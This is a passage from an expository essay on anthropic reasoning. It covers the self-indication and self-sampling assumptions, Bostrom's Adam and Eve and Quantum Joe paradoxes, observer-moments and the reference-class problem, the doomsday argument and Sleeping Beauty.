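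He also points out a strange jump in the view that rejects SIA. Suppose tails creates ten billion people and heads creates some smaller number. Before you learn your room number, your credence in heads is 1/2 whether the smaller number is a billion or one, but it drops to zero if the smaller number is zero. With SIA, your credence falls smoothly as the smaller number shrinks. You would expect the jump given Bostrom's view that existing only tells you there is at least one observer, but it does make his treatment of that single observer look odd.

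Olum accepts that the Presumptuous Philosopher is right if the two theories start out equally likely, but he suggests that they might not. Suppose a stranger offers you ten dollars tomorrow for one dollar today. If you refuse, you presumably think the chance of getting paid is below 10%. You would also refuse if he offered ten million dollars, so you must think the chance of that is below one in ten million. Perhaps a theory's initial probability should also shrink in proportion to the size of the universe it describes, which would cancel the trillion-to-one advantage the philosopher gives the theory with the larger universe.

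In their 2003 reply, *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković say that scientists who prefer simple theories want fewer independent assumptions and free parameters, and don't mind large amounts of matter. Cosmologists are happy to believe in an enormous universe. Bostrom and Ćirković then change the example so that both theories agree about the size of the universe, but T4 implies a trillion times as many observers per unit of space as T3. A penalty for size therefore makes no difference. The philosopher bets ten thousand dollars to one thousand on T4 and loses when an experiment favors T3. The experiment had only a one-in-a-million chance of misleading him, but he started at a trillion to one against T3 and is still a million to one against it, so he bets again.

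Penalising theories for having more observers could block the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion, but the penalty would cancel SIA everywhere, and the doomsday shift would return.

This is a good answer to Olum's suggestion, but it doesn't refute SIA. Bostrom and Ćirković chose an ending in which the philosopher loses. If SIA is correct, that ending had only about one chance in a million, because the experiment would almost certainly have had to give a misleading result. The objection still rests on the strong intuition that he shouldn't have been so confident before the experiment, but the intuition against the doomsday argument is also strong.

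### Other replies to the Presumptuous Philosopher

Bradley Monton agrees that the philosopher in the story is unreasonable, but denies that SIA is to blame. In *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank* (2002), he argues that you can get the doomsday shift from other facts about yourself. For example, he was alone at 323 Main Street in Lexington, Kentucky, for a particular minute on 9 April 2002. If two theories agree about who was there then, SSA gives you a probability of 1/n of being that person, just as it does with a birth rank. So SIA multiplies the odds of T2 by a trillion, Monton's fact divides them by a trillion, and the physicists are back at even odds.

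Bostrom and Ćirković disagree, though they say they lack the space to explain why. Bradley (2005), in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, argues that Monton's construction fails. One weak point is the description of the place. A universe with a trillion times as many observers may also contain a trillion times as many people alone in buildings just like Monton's. The fraction of observers who fit the description is then the same on both theories, so there is no shift. Monton needs to refer to one particular street, but he can distinguish it from its duplicates only because it is the one he was on.

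If Monton is right, his argument also creates a problem for people who use SSA without SIA. With nothing to cancel his factor, they would have to favour the smaller universe by a trillion to one. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) similarly calls the doomsday argument a Presumptuous Philosopher problem in the opposite direction, since it also makes you extremely certain about distant things nobody has observed.

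The statistician Radford Neal rejects both rules. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal 2006), he says you should take into account everything you know, including all your memories, but only as the fact that someone with those memories exists, leaving out the fact that this person is you. The probability that someone has your memories is the same whether humanity dies out in a century or lasts for millions of years, so there is no doomsday shift.

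In most cases this gives the same answers as SSA and SIA together, and Neal shows that the combination has an important advantage over SSA alone. Suppose that on some hypothesis there are C observers in the reference class, and D of them have exactly your evidence. SIA multiplies the prior by C, and SSA multiplies it by D/C:

C × D/C = D

C no longer appears, so your choice of reference class doesn't matter, as long as it includes everyone who might have your evidence. Olum illustrates the same point with chimpanzees. A coin toss creates either ten humans (heads) or ten humans and 990 chimpanzees (tails), and you find that you are human. With SSA alone, you should be 99% sure of heads if chimpanzees belong in the reference class, and 50% sure if they don't. With SIA added, you should be 50% sure in both cases. It is hard to believe that the result of a coin toss could depend on how intelligent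 chimpanzees are, so this seems a better argument for SIA than the fact that it cancels the doomsday shift.

Neal's method still favours theories with many observers, because a more populous universe is more likely to contain someone with exactly your memories. He accepts this when the theories differ in the density of observers, which is the case Bostrom and Ćirković designed as an objection to Olum. When they differ in the size of the universe, he thinks the example is too extreme to draw a clear conclusion from. At this stage he considers only universes too small to be likely to contain your exact double, so his analysis doesn't settle the infinite case.

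In *Alternatives to the self-indication assumption are doomed* (2024), Matthew Adelstein argues that anyone who rejects SIA has to accept the doomsday argument and other, even stranger conclusions, two of which come from Bostrom. If a larger population doesn't make your existence more likely, nothing offsets the evidence you get from being early. He grants that you could avoid this by excluding later people from your reference class, but finds that parochial.

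### Adam, Eve and the deer

In the book's ninth chapter, *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom tests SSA without SIA and with the universal reference class, which contains all past, present and future observers. He had already published most of the test cases in the 2001 *Synthese* paper.

In Serpent's Advice, Adam and Eve are the first two humans. They know that if Eve has a child, they will be driven out of Eden and have billions of descendants, and that otherwise there will never be anyone else. A serpent tells them not to worry. From ordinary evidence, the chance that Eve gets pregnant is about one half. If she doesn't, there are only two people, and Adam and Eve were certain to be the first two. If she does, there are more than two billion, and the probability of being one of the first two is less than one in a billion. So:

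P(pregnant | first two) < (1/2 × 1/1,000,000,000) ÷ (1/2 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 1/2 × 1) ≈ 1 in a billion

Given SSA, the serpent is right. Even with a huge pool of statistics on pregnancy, Eve would still have to treat the risk as negligible. Leslie rejects this result because he thinks the reasoning only works smoothly when the future is already as good as determined. Bostrom disagrees, and adds that we can suppose Adam and Eve live in a deterministic world. The serpent's advice seems no better there.

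In Lazy Adam, the couple have a foolproof way of having a child. Adam is tired of hunting, so they firmly intend to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. The prior probability of a deer that morning is one in ten thousand. With two billion people to come if it doesn't appear:

P(deer | first two) = (1/10,000 × 1) ÷ (1/10,000 × 1 + 9,999/10,000 × 1/1,000,000,000) ≈ 99.999%

Adam can rest and wait, and he can even expect this to work on several mornings if he plans for enough descendants. He needs about 10^40 descendants for ten mornings. For two mornings, he needs about 200 million just to have even odds, so the ten million that Bostrom mentions is too few.

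Adam seems able to summon deer with his mind. In another version, Eve seems to change the past. After Adam shuffles a deck of cards, they resolve to have a child unless the top card is the queen of spades.

SIA would restore the probability of Eve's pregnancy to one half and of the deer's appearance to one in ten thousand, for the same reason that it cancels the doomsday shift. This counts in SIA's favour, as Bostrom and Ćirković admit. They reject SIA because they think its result in the Presumptuous Philosopher case is just as bad as the results it avoids here.

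### Why Adam has no magic powers

Bostrom argues that SSA implies only that Adam should expect a deer, not that one will come. Adam could be perfectly rational and mistaken. An outside observer who knows all the same facts about the world, but isn't in the reference class, would still put the chance at one in ten thousand.

Bostrom uses a simplified version of David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals to decide what would have happened if Adam had tried this. Of the possible worlds in which Adam forms the intention, you look at the one most like ours in its laws and in its history up to that moment. In that world the deer are where they actually were, and no law of nature connects them to Adam's intention, so no deer would have come. Adam can't use this reasoning himself, because he doesn't know, as we do, that many people were born after him.

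Adam's conditional probability of a deer, given that he forms the intention, is close to 1. But if he never forms it, the counterfactual "if he had formed it, a deer would have come" is false. Bostrom explains this apparent contradiction by noting that the conditional probability takes into account Adam's belief that he is one of the first two people, whereas the counterfactual depends only on objective facts about the world. Forming the intention is a sign that a deer will come but doesn't cause it to, just as a falling barometer is a sign of rain but doesn't cause it.

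He makes the same distinction for a plan we might one day be able to carry out. In 2100, a stable world government called UN++ learns that a gamma-ray burst has a 90% chance of damaging human settlements. It resolves to build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans by a thousand if the burst happens. By SSA, the risk then falls below 1%. Bostrom says that even if we can set up such a government, it doesn't follow that we can prevent gamma-ray bursts. We should also think it extremely unlikely that we will ever be in this position, since either the burst would have to not happen or we would have to be among the first thousandth of all humans. With a long list of bursts, both outcomes become astronomically unlikely.

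Olum finds this rather strange and thinks it would be easier to reject the reasoning that made it necessary. Bostrom's distinction seems to answer the charge of magic, but it doesn't make Adam's confidence any more sensible.

Bostrom also says that any probabilistic rule will mislead some people in unusual circumstances, like the ten prisoners with red cells in Dungeon, and that being one of the first two humans is very unusual. Adelstein replies that this misses the objection. A rule that made you 90% sure of heads whenever you felt lucky would be bad because 90% is the wrong credence, whether or not you lost. Similarly, it seems plain that Adam shouldn't expect the deer.

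Adelstein also considers a suggestion by Ćirković that Adam should expect his plan to fall through, since that would keep the population small without a miraculous deer. To rule this out, Adelstein imagines a device that will destroy the world only if a random number between 1 and 50 is 47, at a time when humanity faces few other threats. The most likely way for the population to stay small is then for the number to be 47. If survival would mean a thousand times as many people, SSA raises the probability of 47 from 2% to about 95%.

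### Quantum Joe

Joe is an amateur scientist who has discovered that he is the only observer so far. He builds a quantum device that produces a digit from 0 to 9, each with a chance of one in ten. Unless it produces a zero, another machine will make ten thousand clones of him. If it does, the cloning machine is destroyed and there will never be anyone else. By SSA, Joe should reason:

P(zero | first observer) = (1/10 × 1) ÷ (1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 1/10,001) ≈ 99.9%

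Joe is nearly certain of a zero even though he knows that its physical chance is 10%. This seems to violate Lewis's Principal Principle, which says roughly that if you know the objective chance of an event, your credence should match it. The principle makes an exception for "inadmissible" information, such as a reliable report of the result. Bostrom thinks Joe's knowledge of his own position among observers is also inadmissible. Objective chances summarise patterns in the world and leave out who you are, so Bostrom doesn't find it surprising that learning who you are can move your credence away from the chance. Joe can therefore consistently accept both SSA and the Principal Principle.

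But an ordinary report of the result would come from someone who had seen the device produce it. Joe's position was settled before he switched the device on and would be the same whichever digit came up. Calling his position inadmissible makes Joe consistent but gives no independent reason to trust the 99.9%.

Adlam (2024) would deny that rationality requires either rule. In *Against Self-Location*, she argues that there is no rationally compelling way to assign credences that are purely about where or who you are in the world. Part of her argument draws on Bertrand's paradox, in which spreading probability evenly gives different answers depending on how you describe the possibilities. If she is right, Joe and Eve need not use the 1/n that produces these results.

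Bostrom finds the advice to Eve, Adam and Joe deeply counterintuitive, which is enough to make him look for another rule. He grants that he has no further argument against someone who is comfortable with the advice, and that person can go on using SSA with the universal reference class. Bostrom's own theory allows this as a special case, but it also lets the reference class vary from one moment of an observer's life to another.

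## Choosing a reference class: observer-moments and Bostrom's verdict

Bostrom applies the sampling rule to observer-moments, which are short segments of an observer's life, instead of to whole observers, so that a person's reference class can change during their life. In the book's tenth chapter, *Observation Selection Theory*, he replaces SSA with the strong self-sampling assumption (SSSA), under which you should reason as if your present observer-moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class.

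Bostrom's simplest example is Mr. Amnesiac, the only observer who ever exists. Mr. Amnesiac spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2, and he forgets everything almost at once. Posters in both rooms explain the set-up. Two thirds of his observer-moments are in Room 1, so at any point he should be 2/3 sure that he is there. The betting argument from Dungeon works here too.

It doesn't matter whether observer-moments last five seconds or an hour, as long as they are all the same length. Bostrom suggests measuring them by the amount of thought and experience they contain, so a mind running on a faster computer would have more of them per second. His theory doesn't depend on measuring them this way.

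### An hour in the dark and an hour in the light

Bostrom next adds a timetable to Incubator. As before, the machine makes one black-bearded man on tails, and one black-bearded and one white-bearded man on heads. Each man spends an hour in the dark and then an hour in the light, where he can see his beard in a mirror. If you count one observer-moment per man per hour, there are two on tails and four on heads.

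Suppose they all belong to one reference class. Knowing that you have a black beard is then the situation of one observer-moment in two on tails, and one in four on heads:

P(heads | I know my beard is black) = (1/2 × 1/4) ÷ (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

This is the answer SSA gave in the first version. Suppose instead that the hours in the dark form one class, and that men who know their beards are black are in a different class from men who know theirs are white. Whichever way the coin landed, everyone in the black-bearded man's class knows he has a black beard. His evidence has a probability of 1 on both hypotheses, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Because it was already 1/2 in the dark, Bostrom hasn't reintroduced SIA.

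The earlier argument for 1/3 was that even in the dark, the man should assign this probability conditional on his beard being black. He now sees that it is black.

Bostrom replies that the man has also lost information. In the dark he knew "I am early", meaning that his observer-moment was in the first hour, and this is no longer true. Even the thought "this observer-moment has a black beard" is now about a different observer-moment. Ordinary updating applies when you gain a fact and keep everything else you knew. The man has lost a fact as well, so the conditional probabilities he accepted in the dark don't determine what he should believe in the light.

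This removes the argument that he can't use separate classes, but it doesn't prove that he must. The amnesia chamber has the same weakness, because you are no longer ignorant of your birth rank once you leave it.

### The observation equation

Bostrom's general formula works with any reference class. Take every possible observer-moment that fits your evidence, and give it the prior probability of its world divided by the number of members of its reference class in that world. Add up these shares for the observer-moments in worlds where the hypothesis is true, then divide by the total for all the observer-moments that fit your evidence. In symbols:

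P(h | e) = (1/γ) × Σ P(w)/N

Here h is the hypothesis and e is the evidence. For each observer-moment, w is its world and N is the number of members of its reference class in that world. The sum covers the observer-moments that fit both h and e, and γ is the same sum over all observer-moments that fit e.

In Incubator with a single reference class, the black-bearded man in the light contributes 1/2 ÷ 4 = 1/8 on heads and 1/2 ÷ 2 = 1/4 on tails, so the probability of heads is 1/3. With separate classes, he contributes 1/2 on heads and 1/2 on tails, so the probability of heads is 1/2.

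The equation also shows how the two urns differ from the doomsday argument. You draw ball 7 in some possible worlds and not in others, so P(w) already includes the low chance of drawing it from the large urn. You therefore get 99.999% with any reference class, provided the choice of urn doesn't affect the number of observers. In the doomsday argument, however, every world with enough people has a 60 billionth human, so birth rank can favour the smaller total only through N, which depends on the reference class.

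Bostrom doesn't put numbers on this for the doomsday argument, but we can do so with the earlier example, where H1 is a total of 200 billion people with a prior of 5%, and H2 is a total of 200 trillion. If everyone has the same number of observer-moments and the first 200 billion people all belong to our reference class, the result depends on how many of the later people also belong to it.

| Later people in our class | People in our class if H2 is true | Probability of H1 |
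|---|---|---|
| All | 200 trillion | 98% |
| One in ten | 20.2 trillion | 84% |
| One in a hundred | 2.2 trillion | 37% |
| One in a thousand | 400 billion | 10% |
| None | 200 billion | 5% |

Excluding most of the later people does not eliminate the shift. Even if only one in 55 of them belongs to our class, H1 is about as likely as H2.

### Classes that are too narrow or too wide

Leslie thinks you can use whichever reference class you are interested in. He compares this to estimating the number of red balls in an urn, where you decide what counts as red and then do the calculation. Likewise, you may count three-armed descendants with godlike intelligence as human or leave them out. He even allows a class that contains only people born in the same week as you or later, and says that a suitably low prior will prevent any absurd prediction.

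In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom shows that adjusting the prior can't solve the problem. Suppose you are convinced that there will be people who know who discovered the structure of DNA for exactly as long as there are humans, and you assign a 25% probability to both groups dying out before 2100. You could apply the doomsday argument to all humans or only to the people who know who made the discovery. Both groups end at the same moment, so they have the same prior, but you get different posteriors. The second group only began in the 1950s, so a long future would multiply its size by far more, and using it as the reference class shifts the probability more.

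He also considers a haemophiliac who wonders whether gene therapy will one day eliminate haemophilia. If it did, her position among all haemophiliacs would be less unusually early, but that hardly seems a reason to think it will.

The narrowest class Bostrom considers contains only the observer-moments that you can't tell apart from your own. It is simple and removes the doomsday shift, but Bostrom rejects it because of a case he calls Blackbeards and Whitebeards. Two equally likely theories both say that there are three rooms with one man in each. On T1, two of the men have black beards and the other has a white beard. On T2, one has a black beard and the other two have white beards. You find that your beard is black. Since this is true of two men in three on T1 and one in three on T2, you should be 2/3 sure of T1. But everyone in the narrowest class has a black beard on both theories, so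 if you used that class, your confidence in T1 would stay at 1/2.

The same mistake would make it impossible to test theories of a very large universe. Such a universe probably contains a few observers who measure the wrong temperature for the cosmic background radiation because of illusions or freak accidents. So the fact that somebody has measured about 2.7 kelvin is no evidence that this is the right temperature. It becomes evidence only if most observers in your class would have measured something else if the true temperature were different. Bostrom shows that you only need to widen the class slightly for this, to include observer-moments a little different from your own.

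Bostrom is less firm about ruling out the universal reference class, at the other extreme, because the case against it depends on finding the advice to Adam and Eve unacceptable. He also wants observer-moments to be put in separate classes only when they differ in relevant ways, though he admits he can't define "relevant".

Bostrom mentions one idea that might narrow the choice of reference class further. Perhaps you should follow the rule you expect to be right for the largest fraction of the observer-moments that follow it. Adam's descendants already know that Eve had a child, so they might not count as following the same rule as Adam. But it is hard to tell when two people are following the same rule, and you need some credences before you can work out how often a rule will be right.

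### Is a reference class like a prior?

Bostrom suspects that the choice of reference class will always be partly subjective. He compares it to the choice of a prior, where many philosophers accept that reasonable people with the same evidence can differ.

Neal rejects the comparison between reference classes and priors. He says a prior expresses beliefs about the world but a reference class doesn't, so the choice of reference class shouldn't affect what we believe about human extinction. He tests narrow classes by imagining observers of two types who meet in pairs and share all their information. Suppose theories A and B are equally likely to begin with. There are ten observers of type X under either theory, but ten of type Y under A and a thousand under B. As many observers as possible are in pairs.

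If the Xs use a class of Xs, they stay at 50% for A after learning they have a partner, because every X has one on both theories. If the Ys use a class of Ys, they become 99% sure of A, because every Y has a partner on A but only one in a hundred does on B. An X and a Y could therefore have the same evidence and still disagree about how likely A is.

They would agree if they both used a class that contained all the Xs and Ys, or if they accepted SIA. Their disagreement is a good objection to letting people choose narrow classes freely. It doesn't directly show that we must share a class with people in the distant future, since we can't compare evidence with them.

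### Inconclusive, and in what sense a failure

In the book's eleventh chapter, *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, Bostrom judges uses of anthropic reasoning by how much they depend on the choice of reference class. One use is the usual objection to the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's suggestion that the order we see around us is a chance fluctuation in a mostly disordered universe. Small fluctuations are much more common than large ones, so if Boltzmann were right, we should expect to see far less order than we do. This objection works with any reference class that includes observers just like us except that they see a somewhat smaller ordered region.

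Carter's method of estimating how many improbable steps there were in human evolution requires slightly more of the reference class, but it still works with a wide range of classes. It would fail if you included only people who think their planet is about 4.5 billion years old, and there is no good reason to do that. Bostrom thinks such arguments are scientifically respectable because they depend so little on the choice of class. Similarly, someone with a strange enough prior could see all our evidence and still deny that the Moon is smaller than the Earth, but nobody thinks this makes the Moon's size a matter of opinion.

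The doomsday argument, by contrast, works only if our reference class includes a great many people in the distant future. They may have beliefs and interests very different from ours, and their minds may even run on different hardware. Bostrom says we are under "no rational obligation" to include them.

He adds in a note that the argument gives stronger grounds for doubting that there will be huge numbers of people very similar to us than for doubting that our descendants will survive in any form. Leslie uses a similar point when he says that the choice of reference class may not matter much for the next few centuries, since people alive then would still be recognisably human.

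At the end of his reply to Sowers, Bostrom applies the theory to the Incubator with a hundred cells, where the machine fills all the cells if the coin lands heads and ten if it lands tails. Once you know that you are in cell 7, your credence in heads could be 1/11 or 1/2. It is 1/11 if all the observer-moments share a reference class, and 1/2 if those of people who know their cell number but not how the coin landed form a separate class. He thinks a reasonable person could choose either, though not every choice of class is reasonable.

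Bostrom calls the doomsday argument inconclusive here, but in the book's sixth chapter he says he thinks it "ultimately fails". These statements are compatible. The argument fails to show, as it is supposed to, that anyone who reasons correctly must raise the probability of early extinction. But Bostrom hasn't shown that raising it is a mistake, and he allows people who accept the universal reference class to go on doing so. Bostrom and Ćirković give the same verdict in their reply to Olum, and add that you can consistently reject both the doomsday argument and SIA.

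### Problems with splitting the class

SSSA doesn't weaken the doomsday argument by itself. A forum post, *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption* (2012), applies it to a single wide reference class and predicts an earlier end for humanity than counting births does. If as many births are still to come as in the past, about 100 billion, they will run out in about 700 years at 150 million a year. But most people in the past died young, so person-years are more concentrated in recent centuries than births are. The post puts the past total at one to two trillion person-years, and seven billion people would live that many more in about 200 years. This rough estimate assumes we are at the halfway point and leaves out the priors, but it shows that Bostrom's solution depends on splitting the reference class.

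Bostrom openly gives the strange results of the universal class as a reason for splitting it, which makes the move look ad hoc. He replies that the people he separates differ in ways that matter to the question. The white-bearded man knows that the coin landed heads, while the black-bearded man still doesn't know how it landed.

A small change to Incubator shows a problem with this defence. Suppose the machine makes two men whichever way the coin lands: two with black beards on tails, and one of each on heads. Seeing that your beard is black should now make tails twice as likely as heads, as T1 was in Blackbeards and Whitebeards, because twice as many men have black beards on tails. But the white-bearded man still knows that the coin landed heads. If that is enough to put him in a separate reference class, your credence in tails stays at 1/2. Bostrom could include him here and exclude him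 in the original case, but it is hard to see why, since his state of mind is the same in both.

It is also unclear where to split the class in the doomsday argument. With only two hypotheses, anyone born after the 200 billionth person knows that the larger total is correct. But a realistic prior covers many possible totals, and the 300 billionth person will probably still wonder how many people will follow. Bostrom therefore has to rely on other differences, such as what future people care about or how their minds work. If even a few percent of them are much like us, a large shift remains.

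### Sleeping Beauty and ordinary updating

Critics also doubt that Bostrom can avoid the shift without breaking the rules of ordinary updating. Much of this debate is about the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and wakes on Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, she also wakes on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Some philosophers say 1/2, because she always knew that she would wake up. Others say 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, about a third of the awakenings would follow heads.

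In the book, Bostrom says that Beauty's credence in heads depends on the reference class. It is 1/2 if the class contains only her possible awakenings. It approaches 1/3 if the class also contains many observer-moments outside the experiment, because tails then doubles the small fraction of the class that is in her situation.

In *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, Bostrom (2007) argues that both standard views are wrong and proposes a "hybrid" model, in which Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 when she wakes and still 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday. As in the book, he argues that this is consistent with ordinary updating once you account for how her information about her own position changes. It looks like a mistake because learning that it is Monday rules out one of the two awakenings on tails and nothing on heads.

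The blog post *Sleeping Beauty should remain pure* criticises Bostrom's model using an extreme case in which Beauty wakes a million times if the coin lands tails. When she learns that this is her first awakening, she can rule out 99.9999% of the situations she could have been in if the coin had landed tails, but under the model her credence in tails doesn't change. Bostrom accepts this because otherwise she would have to be almost certain how a fair coin landed, either before or after learning that it was her first awakening.

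A more recent objection uses a variant by Michael Titelbaum, in which someone also tosses a second coin on Tuesday, with no effect on Beauty. She wakes and wonders whether today's coin lands heads. On a view like Bostrom's, she gives probability 1/2 to its being Monday and the first coin landing heads. If she divides the other half equally between the two days, she gives probability 1/4 to its being Tuesday, when the second coin has an even chance of heads. Her credence that today's coin lands heads is therefore 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, although she knows that both coins are fair.

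In *A double-halfer embarrassment*, Ackermans (2025) argues that this is a problem for people who answer 1/2 both before and after Beauty learns the day. They have to say that she should match her credence to the known chance for Monday's coin, but not for "today's coin". People who answer 1/3 don't have this problem.

The doomsday argument raises the same issue, because someone who rejects both the argument and SIA wants to give early extinction the same probability whether or not they know their birth rank. Bostrom's verdict requires only that this be permissible, so that verdict is easier to defend than the claim that Beauty must answer 1/2 both times. But if no acceptable rule permits giving the same probability, he cannot reject both the argument and SIA in this way.

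Bostrom doesn't claim to have solved every problem with this kind of reasoning. In *The Epistemological Mystique of Self-Locating Belief*, he compares three models and finds that each leads to paradoxical results. At the end of the book, he says that the choice of reference class and the treatment of infinite populations may both still hide "deep enigmas".
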